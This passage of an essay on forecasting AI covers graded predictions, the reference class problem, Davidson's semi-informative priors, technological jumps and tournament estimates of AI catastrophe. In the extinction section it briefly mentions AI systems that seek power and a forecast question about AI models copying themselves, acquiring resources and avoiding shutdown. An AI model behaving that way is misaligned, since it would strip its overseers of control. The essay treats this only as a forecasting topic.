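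*AI 2027* is best known for predicting automated coding and superintelligence, and the dates it gave for them have not yet arrived. The scenario described the path its writers thought most likely. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 at the time, while the model behind the scenario gave late 2028. Their forecasts have since moved both earlier and later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

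### Bold forecasts that failed

Other bold forecasts of AI progress have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent public predictions. By September 2026 it had graded five, and one had come true while four had failed. Because the site chooses the most prominent predictions, one in five is not a base rate for bold forecasts about AI.

The best known is from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and the country has a shortage of them. The site counts this as a miss because it grades the forecast on jobs. Hinton predicted that AI would read scans better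 than radiologists, which the number of radiologists does not test directly. But the advice he drew from the prediction was bad, because medical schools that followed it would have made the shortage worse.

The other failures were executives' predictions for 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human. Amodei seems to have been wrong mainly about the timing, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Todd suggests reading "in six months" in such claims as "in six to 18 months". This helps people make plans, but a forecaster who gave the original deadline a high probability still scores badly.

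Kokotajlo and his colleagues were more accurate about agents than Altman was. They wrote that the agents of 2025 would be unreliable and would struggle to find widespread use, and when they later graded their forecasts, they concluded that this had happened. They forecast slow adoption in the first year even though they expected a great deal from AI within two years.

Some of the largest claims are still unresolved. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei predicting that AI will be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Musk predicting that it will certainly exceed all humans combined by 2030. Expressing certainty amounts to a forecast of 100%, which scores only slightly better than 95% if the event happens and, under the logarithmic score, receives an infinite penalty if it does not.

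Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, bet the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. This is evidence that Yudkowsky's probability was better than Christiano's, but not that he had confidently foreseen the event. He could have taken the bet while thinking the event unlikely, as long as Christiano thought it even less likely.

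### Where little changed

Cautious forecasts about the whole economy have been accurate so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and none has appeared. AI companies' revenue can grow nearly fivefold in a year without noticeably changing national figures, because annual revenue of $100 billion is equivalent to about a third of 1% of US output.

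Mayland expects a similar delay with self-driving taxis, which provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. He forecast 2.2% for 2027, about three doublings in three years, while the median expert forecast 7.3%. He thinks regulation, manufacturing and the need to expand city by city will slow their growth, however good the technology becomes. The 2027 figure will be a useful test because he and the experts both expect fast growth and disagree mainly about how quickly people can put a working technology to use.

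Forecasts of political change have done worse than forecasts of technical change, sometimes in the same document. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews the claims in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He also predicted a big surge in AI propaganda, an internet split into separate ideological worlds, and AI that shifted people's political views, but these mostly did not happen. *AI 2027* similarly predicted that China would centralize its AI projects by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

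Kokotajlo and his colleagues call their forecast of public concern about AI their biggest error. They wonder whether they chose a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year ago, yet the survey figure has not risen. Looking for a better measure after a miss invites suspicion, but their doubt is reasonable because the survey asks for the country's single most important problem. Someone can become much more worried about AI and still answer "inflation".

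The years from 2021 to 2025 were quiet for the politics of AI, and Nardo argues that the quiet ended in mid-2026. A no-change forecast that worked in those years may work less well when governments are reacting to AI month by month. Nardo worries that a good record on technical questions is weak evidence that a forecaster will predict these reactions well.

### Which outside view came closest

The table sorts the questions by the kind of forecast that came closest.

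| Forecast | Questions on which it came closest |
|---|---|
| The status quo persists | Carbon capture from the air, public concern about AI in 2025, economic output and employment, the independence of China's AI companies |
| The measured trend continues | RE-Bench in 2025, the number of US radiologists |
| The trend speeds up | AI companies' revenue in 2025, time horizons in 2026, famous open problems in mathematics |

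SWE-bench Verified fits none of the three, because scores rose more slowly than the earlier trend suggested even though models had not yet reached the maximum score.

Forecasters could have come closer on the revenue question without abandoning the outside view, although the last row seems to favour people who departed from it altogether. Many of the people Epoch AI surveyed extrapolated growth of two or three times a year. Even with the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, that gives at most $19.2 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion. But most of the total came from two companies that were growing at very different rates. OpenAI began 2025 with about $5.5 billion and Anthropic with about $0.9 billion, and Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Tripling OpenAI's figure and multiplying Anthropic's by ten gives $25.5 billion. Extrapolating each company separately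 would have recovered more than half of the shortfall, without any theory about why growth should speed up.

That calculation is easy to find now that we know the answer. A forecaster at the time also had good reason to doubt that a company could keep growing tenfold, since very few do for long. She therefore had to choose which trend to extrapolate, and the result depended on her choice.

The same choice largely determines whether FrontierMath scores sped up in 2026. Benchmark scores cannot pass 100%, so it is natural to extrapolate by assuming that the odds of a correct answer grow by a constant factor each year. At the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%, or odds of 0.69. The growth factor could be measured from the 24% that o3 scored a year earlier, or from the 2% that was the record just before that.

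| Score at the end of 2024 | Growth in the odds during 2025 | Extrapolated score, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 2.2 times | 55% |
| 2% | 34 times | 91% |

The actual score was 94%. Someone who started the trend at 24% would say that progress had sped up enormously, while someone who started it at 2% would say that the trend had continued. Neither starting point is obviously right. The jump to 24% happened within weeks, and starting at 2% counts it as a normal part of a year's progress, while starting at 24% leaves it out.

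Most of the people who forecast benchmarks and revenue well thus used an outside view, as their critics did. They extrapolated a recent, steep trend, while their critics expected a return to a slower one or no change at all. Choosing the steep trend still took a judgement about the case, in particular that the methods behind the gains since 2024 would keep working. Todd had argued this in March 2025, naming four sources of progress that he expected to last until 2028. On Kokotajlo's list, an extrapolation chosen for such a reason is also an inside view.

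Forecasts about mathematics come closer to a true departure from base rates. There was no trend in solved Millennium problems to extend, and the base rate came from human mathematicians. Forecasters who went well above it had to believe either that rising scores on problems with known answers would carry over to problems without them, or that a company was being honest about its unpublished work. They were right, but the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came within three months of each other and from the same wave of progress, so they are closer to one success than two. The executives' failed predictions for 2025 also rested on what companies knew about their own work, so it is hard to say how much more weight the next such statement deserves.

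## Choosing a reference class when several are defensible

Forecasters who extended the FrontierMath trend from different starting scores would have reached very different forecasts for 2026. Base rates pose the same difficulty because a case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no neutral rule for choosing among them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

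### One case, many base rates

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. This rule is hard to apply to Meehl's chance of dying within the year. He belongs both to the class of men of 75 with a damaged heart valve and to the class of men of 75 who walk five miles a day, and neither class contains the other. The narrower class of men who fit both descriptions may be too small to provide reliable statistics. Reichenbach's rule also doesn't specify how many cases make statistics reliable.

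Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects all the main accounts of probability, though people often treat it as a problem only for those who define probability as a frequency. Someone who thinks of probability as a personal degree of belief still needs a reason to match her belief to one frequency and not another. Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional, so a 10% chance given one description of a case doesn't contradict a 40% chance given another. But he concedes that this doesn't tell a forecaster which of the two to act on.

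A narrower reference class matches the forecaster's case more closely but contains fewer past cases. Suppose the event she cares about has a true frequency of 30%, and she knows of ten past cases exactly like it. The frequency she observes in those ten will be right on average, but there is about a 30% chance that she will find at most one event or at least five. Her expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 10 = 0.021. She also has 1,000 looser matches, in which the true frequency is 20%. The frequency she observes there will almost certainly be close to 20%, so her squared error will be about (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01. Using a wrong base rate raises her expected Brier score by exactly this squared error, so the looser class gives her a better expected score until she has 21 close matches. In practice she can't do this calculation, because she doesn't know how far the frequency in the broad class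 is from the true frequency for her case.

People who make thousands of forecasts can test which reference class works best. A retailer, for example, can group its products by season, price or supplier, and keep whichever grouping best predicts later sales. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, argues that making many predictions at once helps to reduce the problem of choosing a class, but that statistical tools cannot solve it for an individual case. Whether AI will transform the economy or destroy humanity is an individual case, so forecasters cannot choose its reference class by trial.

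### Rival classes for AI

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreement about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will transform society is mostly about the history of technology, not the machines. The table lists six parts of that history that people use as reference classes.

| Reference class | What happened | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measured AI capabilities | Scores have risen steeply since 2024 | Abilities will keep rising steeply |
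| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity | Large economic effects took decades | Large economic effects will take decades |
| Predictions of human-level AI | The deadlines that have come due passed without it | The next deadline will probably pass too |
| Changes in the rate of economic growth | Farming and industry each sped growth up enormously | Growth could speed up enormously again |
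| Species that met a more capable species | Many died out | Humanity could die out |
| New technologies | None has caused human extinction | AI will not either |

Kokotajlo and others who expect AI to automate its own development rely mostly on measured capabilities. They extend the trend until AI can do the work of AI researchers, then argue that progress will speed up because AI will be improving itself. The trend provides an outside view only up to that point, and the forecast for what follows rests on an argument about how research works.

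Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues for the second class and compares AI to electricity and the internet. Electricity is the usual example of slow adoption. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories gained little productivity from electric motors until the 1920s, after they had reorganized their production floors around them.

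In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the argument to apply to a period of much faster technical progress. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they think people and organizations will change more slowly and so set the pace. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They attribute to many AI chief executives the contrasting view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They also criticize people who point out the obstacles without considering how to reduce them, since governments could make drug testing faster.

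The two camps therefore disagree less about the trend than about whether AI will change AI research the way electricity changed factories. An AI company that uses its own models doesn't need to persuade customers or wait for regulators, so the slow spread of electricity is a poor guide to how quickly AI will change the company's own work. Kapoor and colleagues answer that most tests of AI's research ability use tasks whose results are easy to check, and that AI does much worse on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. This is direct evidence about AI's ability to do open-ended research, but only for the agents they tested, and people who made similar arguments about mathematics were wrong within two years.

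Failed predictions about AI go back to the field's early days. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. This record is a good reason to doubt a confident date, but it is weaker evidence that progress will be slow, because forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress on benchmarks and mathematics.

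The economist Robin Hanson uses past accelerations in economic growth as his reference class. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years in modern times. Growth sped up about 280-fold the first time and 60-fold the second. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But the class contains only two events, thousands of years apart, so it provides almost no evidence about when another would come or whether AI would cause it.

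The last two classes support opposite conclusions about extinction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on a more capable species. Less worried people reply that humanity has feared many technologies and survived them all. But no one could have seen any other outcome, because a technology that killed everyone would have left no observers. The record is still some evidence against very high risks, since a smaller disaster could have killed a tenth of humanity and left plenty of people to report it.

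### The argument over "outside view"

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a mailing list in October 2005. Yudkowsky wrote that no past situations were similar enough to the arrival of AI to permit an outside view. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that useful comparisons do not need near-identical cases. He suggested collecting past predictions of events that the predictors considered unprecedented, then counting how many happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky answered under the same heading that a forecaster can't make up a class that isn't immediately obvious and call the result an outside view.

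Hanson's count would be useful, but it would have to include forgotten predictions. It would also put the atomic bomb in the same class as perpetual-motion machines, though a physicist in 1940 could have told them apart. The rate for the whole class is therefore a starting point, and a little knowledge of the case should change the estimate considerably.

Yudkowsky later made a broader objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He thinks people invoke the outside view to end an argument, which is justified only when the evidence is good enough to settle the matter, such as a series of replicated experiments. He accepts that the method works for questions like how long Christmas shopping will take, where someone has a dozen past cases that differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other. But a forecaster looking 20 years ahead might have a hundred reference classes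 to choose from, and Yudkowsky thinks that choosing one assumes the conclusion. He prefers to discuss, step by step, how a particular AI system would work.

Defenders of the outside view had several replies. One reader, commenting on *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, recalled that people had also said the old rules did not apply to the dotcom economy, and recommended an open mind, "but a wary open mind". Another pointed out that Yudkowsky's preference relies on a reference class too, because he placed AI among the subjects that people understand best by working through details. Testing whether people do predict such subjects better that way would require a count of past results, which nobody in the exchange had.

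In the same comments, someone asked why the obvious outside view on meeting aliens wasn't to extrapolate from contacts between peoples, which have become more peaceful as technology advanced, and conclude that the aliens would be very peaceful. The reply was that people search selectively for a reference class that supports what they already think.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* applies the outside view to Yudkowsky himself. It argues that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career, and that this is a reason to give his estimates of AI risk less weight. That record should also include his successful bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person's record is a small reference class, and counting only his hits or only his misses can make it support either side.

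Two years before writing *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo summarized the research on superforecasting and recommended using the outside view far more than comes naturally. He later came to think that people's loose use of the term was doing more harm than good. Some readers agreed about the misuse but wanted to keep the term. One thought it would be better to say plainly that people give outside views too much weight. Another said that stopping to take the outside view had often improved his forecasts. But saying "I extrapolated the last two years of scores" instead of "I took the outside view," which could mean any row of the table above, takes little extra effort and gives others something to check.

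### Semi-informative priors

In 2021, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy tried to combine several weak reference classes into a forecast of when AGI will arrive. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and each year learned only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not yet arrived. He then asked what probability that person should give to AGI arriving by 2036.

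As Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains, the simplest version of the model treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, the rule that gives 10% to 12% for Trump's nomination. After 64 failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of failing for 16 more years is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%

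That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance for the first decade is 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a more realistic figure for the first year, which he took from reference classes. If the first-year chance is 1/N and n years have since failed, the chance of success in the next year falls to 1/(N + n), and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is

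m ÷ (N − 1 + n + m)

With a first-year chance of 1/300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, the formula gives 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2. The formula assumes a particular degree of confidence in the first-year chance. Davidson also varied that confidence, but within the range he found reasonable, it affected the result much less than the first-year chance did.

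The table shows his four classes, with the last column calculated from the formula.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field tried to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
| Technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
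| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6% |

Davidson thought the first class was the most relevant, but it had only 11 examples, and he had found them by looking for successes. They took a median of 75 years. The conjectures had the best data, but he thought they were the least relevant because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He called all four arguments weak, chose 1/300 as his central figure, and considered anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 plausible.

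He then changed what counts as a trial. Research effort and computing power had been growing rapidly, so counting in those units puts more trials before 2036. Under his central assumptions, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4% when he counts years, 8% when he counts researchers' work, and 15% when he counts computing power. He gave each version a weight, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

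The method shows that decades of failure are weaker evidence against AGI than they seem. Someone who thought from the start that AGI would take centuries should barely react to 64 years without it. Someone who now thinks the chance of AGI by 2036 is well below 5% must have had a very low estimate before the research began, because the failures since then can't justify that forecast on their own.

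But the person in isolation knows nothing about what AI can do. Six more years without AGI, from 2021 to 2026, lower the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370. In those years AI went from failing at school mathematics to reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and then to solving problems that had been open for decades. The calculation doesn't include this progress. Davidson listed this as a weakness and offered his figure as a prior for forecasters to update. Quoting 8% today as the outside view on AGI leaves out most of the evidence.

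### How often technologies jump

A separate question is whether AI will improve steadily or jump far ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, looked for jumps in 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of earlier progress. If a record stood at 600 and had been rising by two a year, reaching 800 five years later would be 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. Jumps of more than 100 years counted as large, and a jump counted as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke from it.

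*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that caused large, robust jumps. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power, and then the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT. Until 1858, a message took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship. That year, a telegraph cable carried one in hours.

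The base rate depends heavily on what we divide by.

| Counted per | Frequency of large, robust jumps |
|---|---|
| Trend | 32% had at least one |
| Year of a trend | 0.1% |
| New record in a trend | 1.4% |

If an AI benchmark sets five new records a year, the rate per record implies about a 7% chance of a large jump each year. That is around 70 times the chance implied by the rate per year, though both come from the same data. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so all three rates are probably too high for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found a big jump in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. If only a third of those met the stricter standard, the rate would be 8%.

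The size of a jump depends on the trend we compare it with. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Compared with a steady exponential trend in the size of warships, it was about 400 years early. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and compared with that trend, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

Some jumps were predictable from trends that people could have watched. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the ocean liners of the time, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes then improved steadily in speed and range, but the record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped in 1919, when the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner. A forecaster watching only crossing times would not have foreseen the jump. AI could produce similar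 jumps in work that requires many steps, since an agent that fails at one step may be of little use until it can do them all.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of even ten years. Chess programs improved so smoothly that being four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out, and AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead on image recognition. But defining jumps by years of progress suits slow trends. METR's time horizon has been doubling at least every seven months or so. A century at that rate is about 170 doublings, which no single model could achieve, so a rapid trend can transform an industry without ever counting as a jump.

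Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Of the 38 trends, 15 had such a change at some point, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should be less quick to assume that progress will return to its old rate.

### The split over extinction

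Forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe (the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years) or extinction (a fall in population below 5,000). Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
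| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Other people's estimates vary even more. Hadshar lists figures for 2120 ranging from James Fodor's 0.0005% to the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, although Ord's covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential. Ord put the risk from natural causes at only 0.01%, which is about what we would get by assuming that species last a million years on average. A reference class therefore largely determines the estimate for natural disasters, but it has very little influence on the estimate for AI.

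Some estimates do without a class. Joseph Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for a series of steps, ending with AI systems that seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 13.5%

Yudkowsky prefers this kind of step-by-step reasoning, which lets others see exactly where they disagree. But all four numbers are judgements, and if each were a quarter lower, the answer would fall to about 4%.

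In the tournament teams' written arguments, those who doubted that advanced AI would arrive in time correctly noted that past forecasts about it had a poor record, while those who expected it correctly noted that recent progress had often beaten forecasts.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. People who did this well gave lower risks. Among the top fifth, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, but these groups included only 16 superforecasters and five experts. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting one another, and they are a small community that often discusses forecasts.

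The 38 short-run questions that have come due offered a better test, but the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on them and their estimates of long-run risk. The record so far therefore gives little support for trusting the low estimates because superforecasters made them, or the high ones because the experts did better on AI benchmarks. The next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

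The groups disagree about more than when AGI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume AGI by 2070. The experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Under that assumption, the experts' median was still about six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

The institute then brought together 22 people with more extreme views, as its research director describes in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. Each person spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger judged that they came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates barely moved.

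The researchers had hoped that the two groups disagreed about what would happen by 2030, so they asked how each group would change its estimate if particular events occurred. On average, learning the answer to the most useful question would close only about one point of the 25-point gap. One question was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they did not expect to change their minds.

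The two groups agreed more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant areas. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the death of half of humanity along with a large fall in wellbeing, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly powerful AI would become dangerous. Karger thinks differences in longer-run expectations and general worldview explain the rest better than a lack of discussion does. This fits Fisher and Severini's account of such debates as disagreements about history.

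The difference mattered less for some decisions. Superforecasters and experts in the tournament both gave AI risk the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce the most serious risks.

### Testing a reference class

A forecaster can test a reference class on cases she did not have in mind when she chose it. Laplace's rule fails this test because in 1956 it would have made AGI almost certain within a decade. Davidson tried a similar test on his own figures by asking what they implied for ten other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020. He put the expected number of successes among them within ten years below 0.5, so he kept the first-year chance below 1/100.

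A forecaster who used electricity as the reference class for AI in early 2025 would correctly have expected little effect on national output by now. If she had also used it to forecast AI companies' revenue, her forecast would probably have been far too low. The class seems to work better for whole economies than for leading AI companies, and she could use it to forecast output without using it to forecast revenue.

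The forecaster should also name the reference class before she knows what rate it gives. In 2015, writers reached opposite conclusions about Trump's lead by listing different front-runners. She can make it harder to choose a class for its answer by writing down every class she would accept before looking up the rates, or by asking someone who does not know her view to draw up the list. If the rates turn out to be 1%, 8% and 40%, she should report all three, because the spread is informative, and decide separately how to weigh them.

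Finally, she should ask whether the class bears on her question. The number of radiologists could not show whether AI reads scans better than they do. The slow spread of electricity is evidence about when AI will change the economy, but not about when it will outperform researchers. Hanson's growth record concerns how large a change might be, not when it will happen. The poor record of AI predictions does concern dates, but both groups in the follow-up expected powerful AI by 2100, so that record can't explain why one group put the risk 250 times higher than the other.

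For extinction caused by AI, no available class passes this last check. Gorillas did not design humans, and no earlier technology could make plans of its own. A forecaster can still use those cases to argue that a risk is possible or that people tend to exaggerate such risks. But if she quotes a base rate from them, she should specify what kind of event it describes.

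## Deciding how far to move from the base rate

A forecaster who has looked up the rates for several reference classes still has to settle on one number. She can do so in seven steps:

1. Name two to four reference classes before studying the details of the case.
2. Look up their base rates and weight them by how well each class matches the case and how many past cases it contains.
3. List the specific evidence, and ask how likely each item would be if the event were coming and if it were not.
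4. Drop whatever the base rate already reflects, and combine the rest.
5. Shrink the resulting move by as much as her own record suggests.
6. Write down what would reverse the forecast.
7. Score it when the outcome comes in.

### Working through a case

Suppose a newspaper reports that a government minister hid a payment, and the opposition calls on him to resign. A forecaster wants to estimate the chance that he will resign within three months. Suppose also that in his country, two of the eight ministers caught hiding payments resigned (25%), as did 15 of the 100 whose resignation the opposition had demanded for any reason (15%). The small class matches the case better, but chance affects the large class's rate less. She averages the two rates and starts from 20%.

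She then lists what she knows about this minister and estimates how often she would see each item among ministers who leave and among those who stay.

| Evidence | Ministers who go | Ministers who stay | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prime minister declines to express full confidence in him | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| A second newspaper reports another hidden payment | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| A columnist writes that he is finished | 70% | 70% | 1 |

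The forecaster leaves out the columnist's article because columnists write the same things about ministers who survive. The forecaster also leaves out the opposition's demand that the minister resign. Every minister in the larger class faced such a demand, so the 15% already reflects it.

The three ratios multiply to 6, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 6:4, or 60%. Multiplying is correct only if each item adds something new. If the prime minister hedged because of the second payment, his hedging is weaker evidence. Among ministers with two reported payments, he might hedge on 75% of those who go and 50% of those who stay, a ratio of 1.5. The combined ratio would be 3 and the forecast 43%. But he spoke the day before the second report appeared, so she keeps her forecast at 60%.

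### Shrinking the move

Her past departures usually went in the right direction but were about twice as large as the results justified, so she halves this one. She works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. The base rate of 20% has log-odds of −1.39 and the proposed 60% has log-odds of 0.41. The midpoint is −0.49, or a probability of 38%. She would get the same answer by replacing the combined likelihood ratio of 6 with its square root, 2.45. Keeping a quarter of the move would give 28%, and keeping three-quarters would give 49%.

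Shrinking the forecast toward the base rate also makes the departure easier to justify. By the break-even rule, a forecast of 60% beats the base rate only if more than 40% of such ministers leave office, while a forecast of 38% beats it if more than 29% do.

A forecaster can use her record to decide what fraction of each move from the base rate to keep. Suppose she moved 100 forecasts from 10% to 40%. If 30 of the events happened, she should have kept 75% of each move in log-odds, and if 20 happened, she should have kept 45%. When her moves differ in size, she can recalculate her old forecasts with a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of each move, and see which version has the best Brier score. She should also try fractions above one, since some people move too little. Tetlock's foxes moved only 59% as far as Bayes' rule required after a surprise.

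Even after 100 forecasts, with 20 of the events happening, the right fraction could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to three-quarters. A beginner with no record can reasonably start with half, which was close to the best correction for sales planners at one company, though planners at others needed a different correction or none.

A forecaster should move the full distance from the base rate when the evidence is decisive and anyone can check it. The professor in Meehl's example had an 84% chance of going to the cinema before he broke his leg, and perhaps 1% afterwards. Halving that move in log-odds would give him a 19% chance of going in a hip cast. A forecaster's record of misjudging hints and moods is a poor guide to how far she should trust a plaster cast, so forecasters should keep separate records for the two kinds of evidence.

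### Kahneman's simpler correction

Kahneman's correction for quantities starts from the average for the reference class and, without using likelihood ratios, moves the forecast towards the figure the evidence seems to suggest, in proportion to how well that evidence predicts the outcome. Suppose students at a college have an average grade of 3.0, and an applicant's interview is as impressive as one would expect from a student with 3.8. If interview impressions have a correlation of 0.3 with later grades, the forecast should move 30% of the distance, to 3.24. It would stay at 3.0 if the correlation were zero and reach 3.8 only if the correlation were perfect. The publisher who kept 60% of his expected gain in sales was applying the same rule.

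Forecasters can also apply the rule to probabilities. Moving halfway from 20% to 60% gives 40%, almost the same as the 38% from log-odds. The two methods differ much more for rare events. Halfway from 1% to 50% is 25.5% on the probability scale and 9% in log-odds. Averaging the probabilities suits a forecaster who thinks her evidence is equally likely to be fully sound or worthless, as with a tip from a source who may have invented it. Averaging the log-odds suits a forecaster who knows she tends to overrate evidence that is real but weak.

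### Planning for a reversal

Before the forecaster publishes her 38% estimate, she writes down what would change it. She might expect an inquiry to clear 10% of the ministers who later leave office and 40% of those who stay, a likelihood ratio of a quarter. If the inquiry clears this minister, the forecast should fall to about 13%. Setting the ratio in advance will make it harder for her to explain the news away.

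She also records the base rate of 20%, the unshrunk 60% and the final 38%. Without the 60%, she could later check whether her forecasts beat the base rate, but not whether she was right to halve her moves.

### An AI question

The same steps apply to forecasting whether an AI agent will reach 80% on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced this test of whether AI agents can do real freelance work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test consists of 240 projects in 23 fields, including design, architecture, data analysis and video animation, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's.

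When the test was released in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, later scored 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations that built the test. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. A score of 80% would require 192 projects.

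We can extend the trend in odds, as with FrontierMath. The odds rose 27-fold in 13 months, from about 1:39 in October 2025 to 0.7:1 in November 2026. A score of 80% means odds of 4:1, another 5.7-fold increase. If the odds kept growing at the same rate, they would get there in about seven months, around June 2027. The trend gives about 16.5% eight months after the release, close to the 15.8% that Fable 5 scored at about that time. Even a steady gain of three percentage points a month would bring the score to 80% in December 2027, just before the deadline.

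### Are the two scores comparable?

Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions, not better models. The Center for AI Safety now gives each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It has also added a second agent that criticises the work until it has no more objections or the budget runs out.

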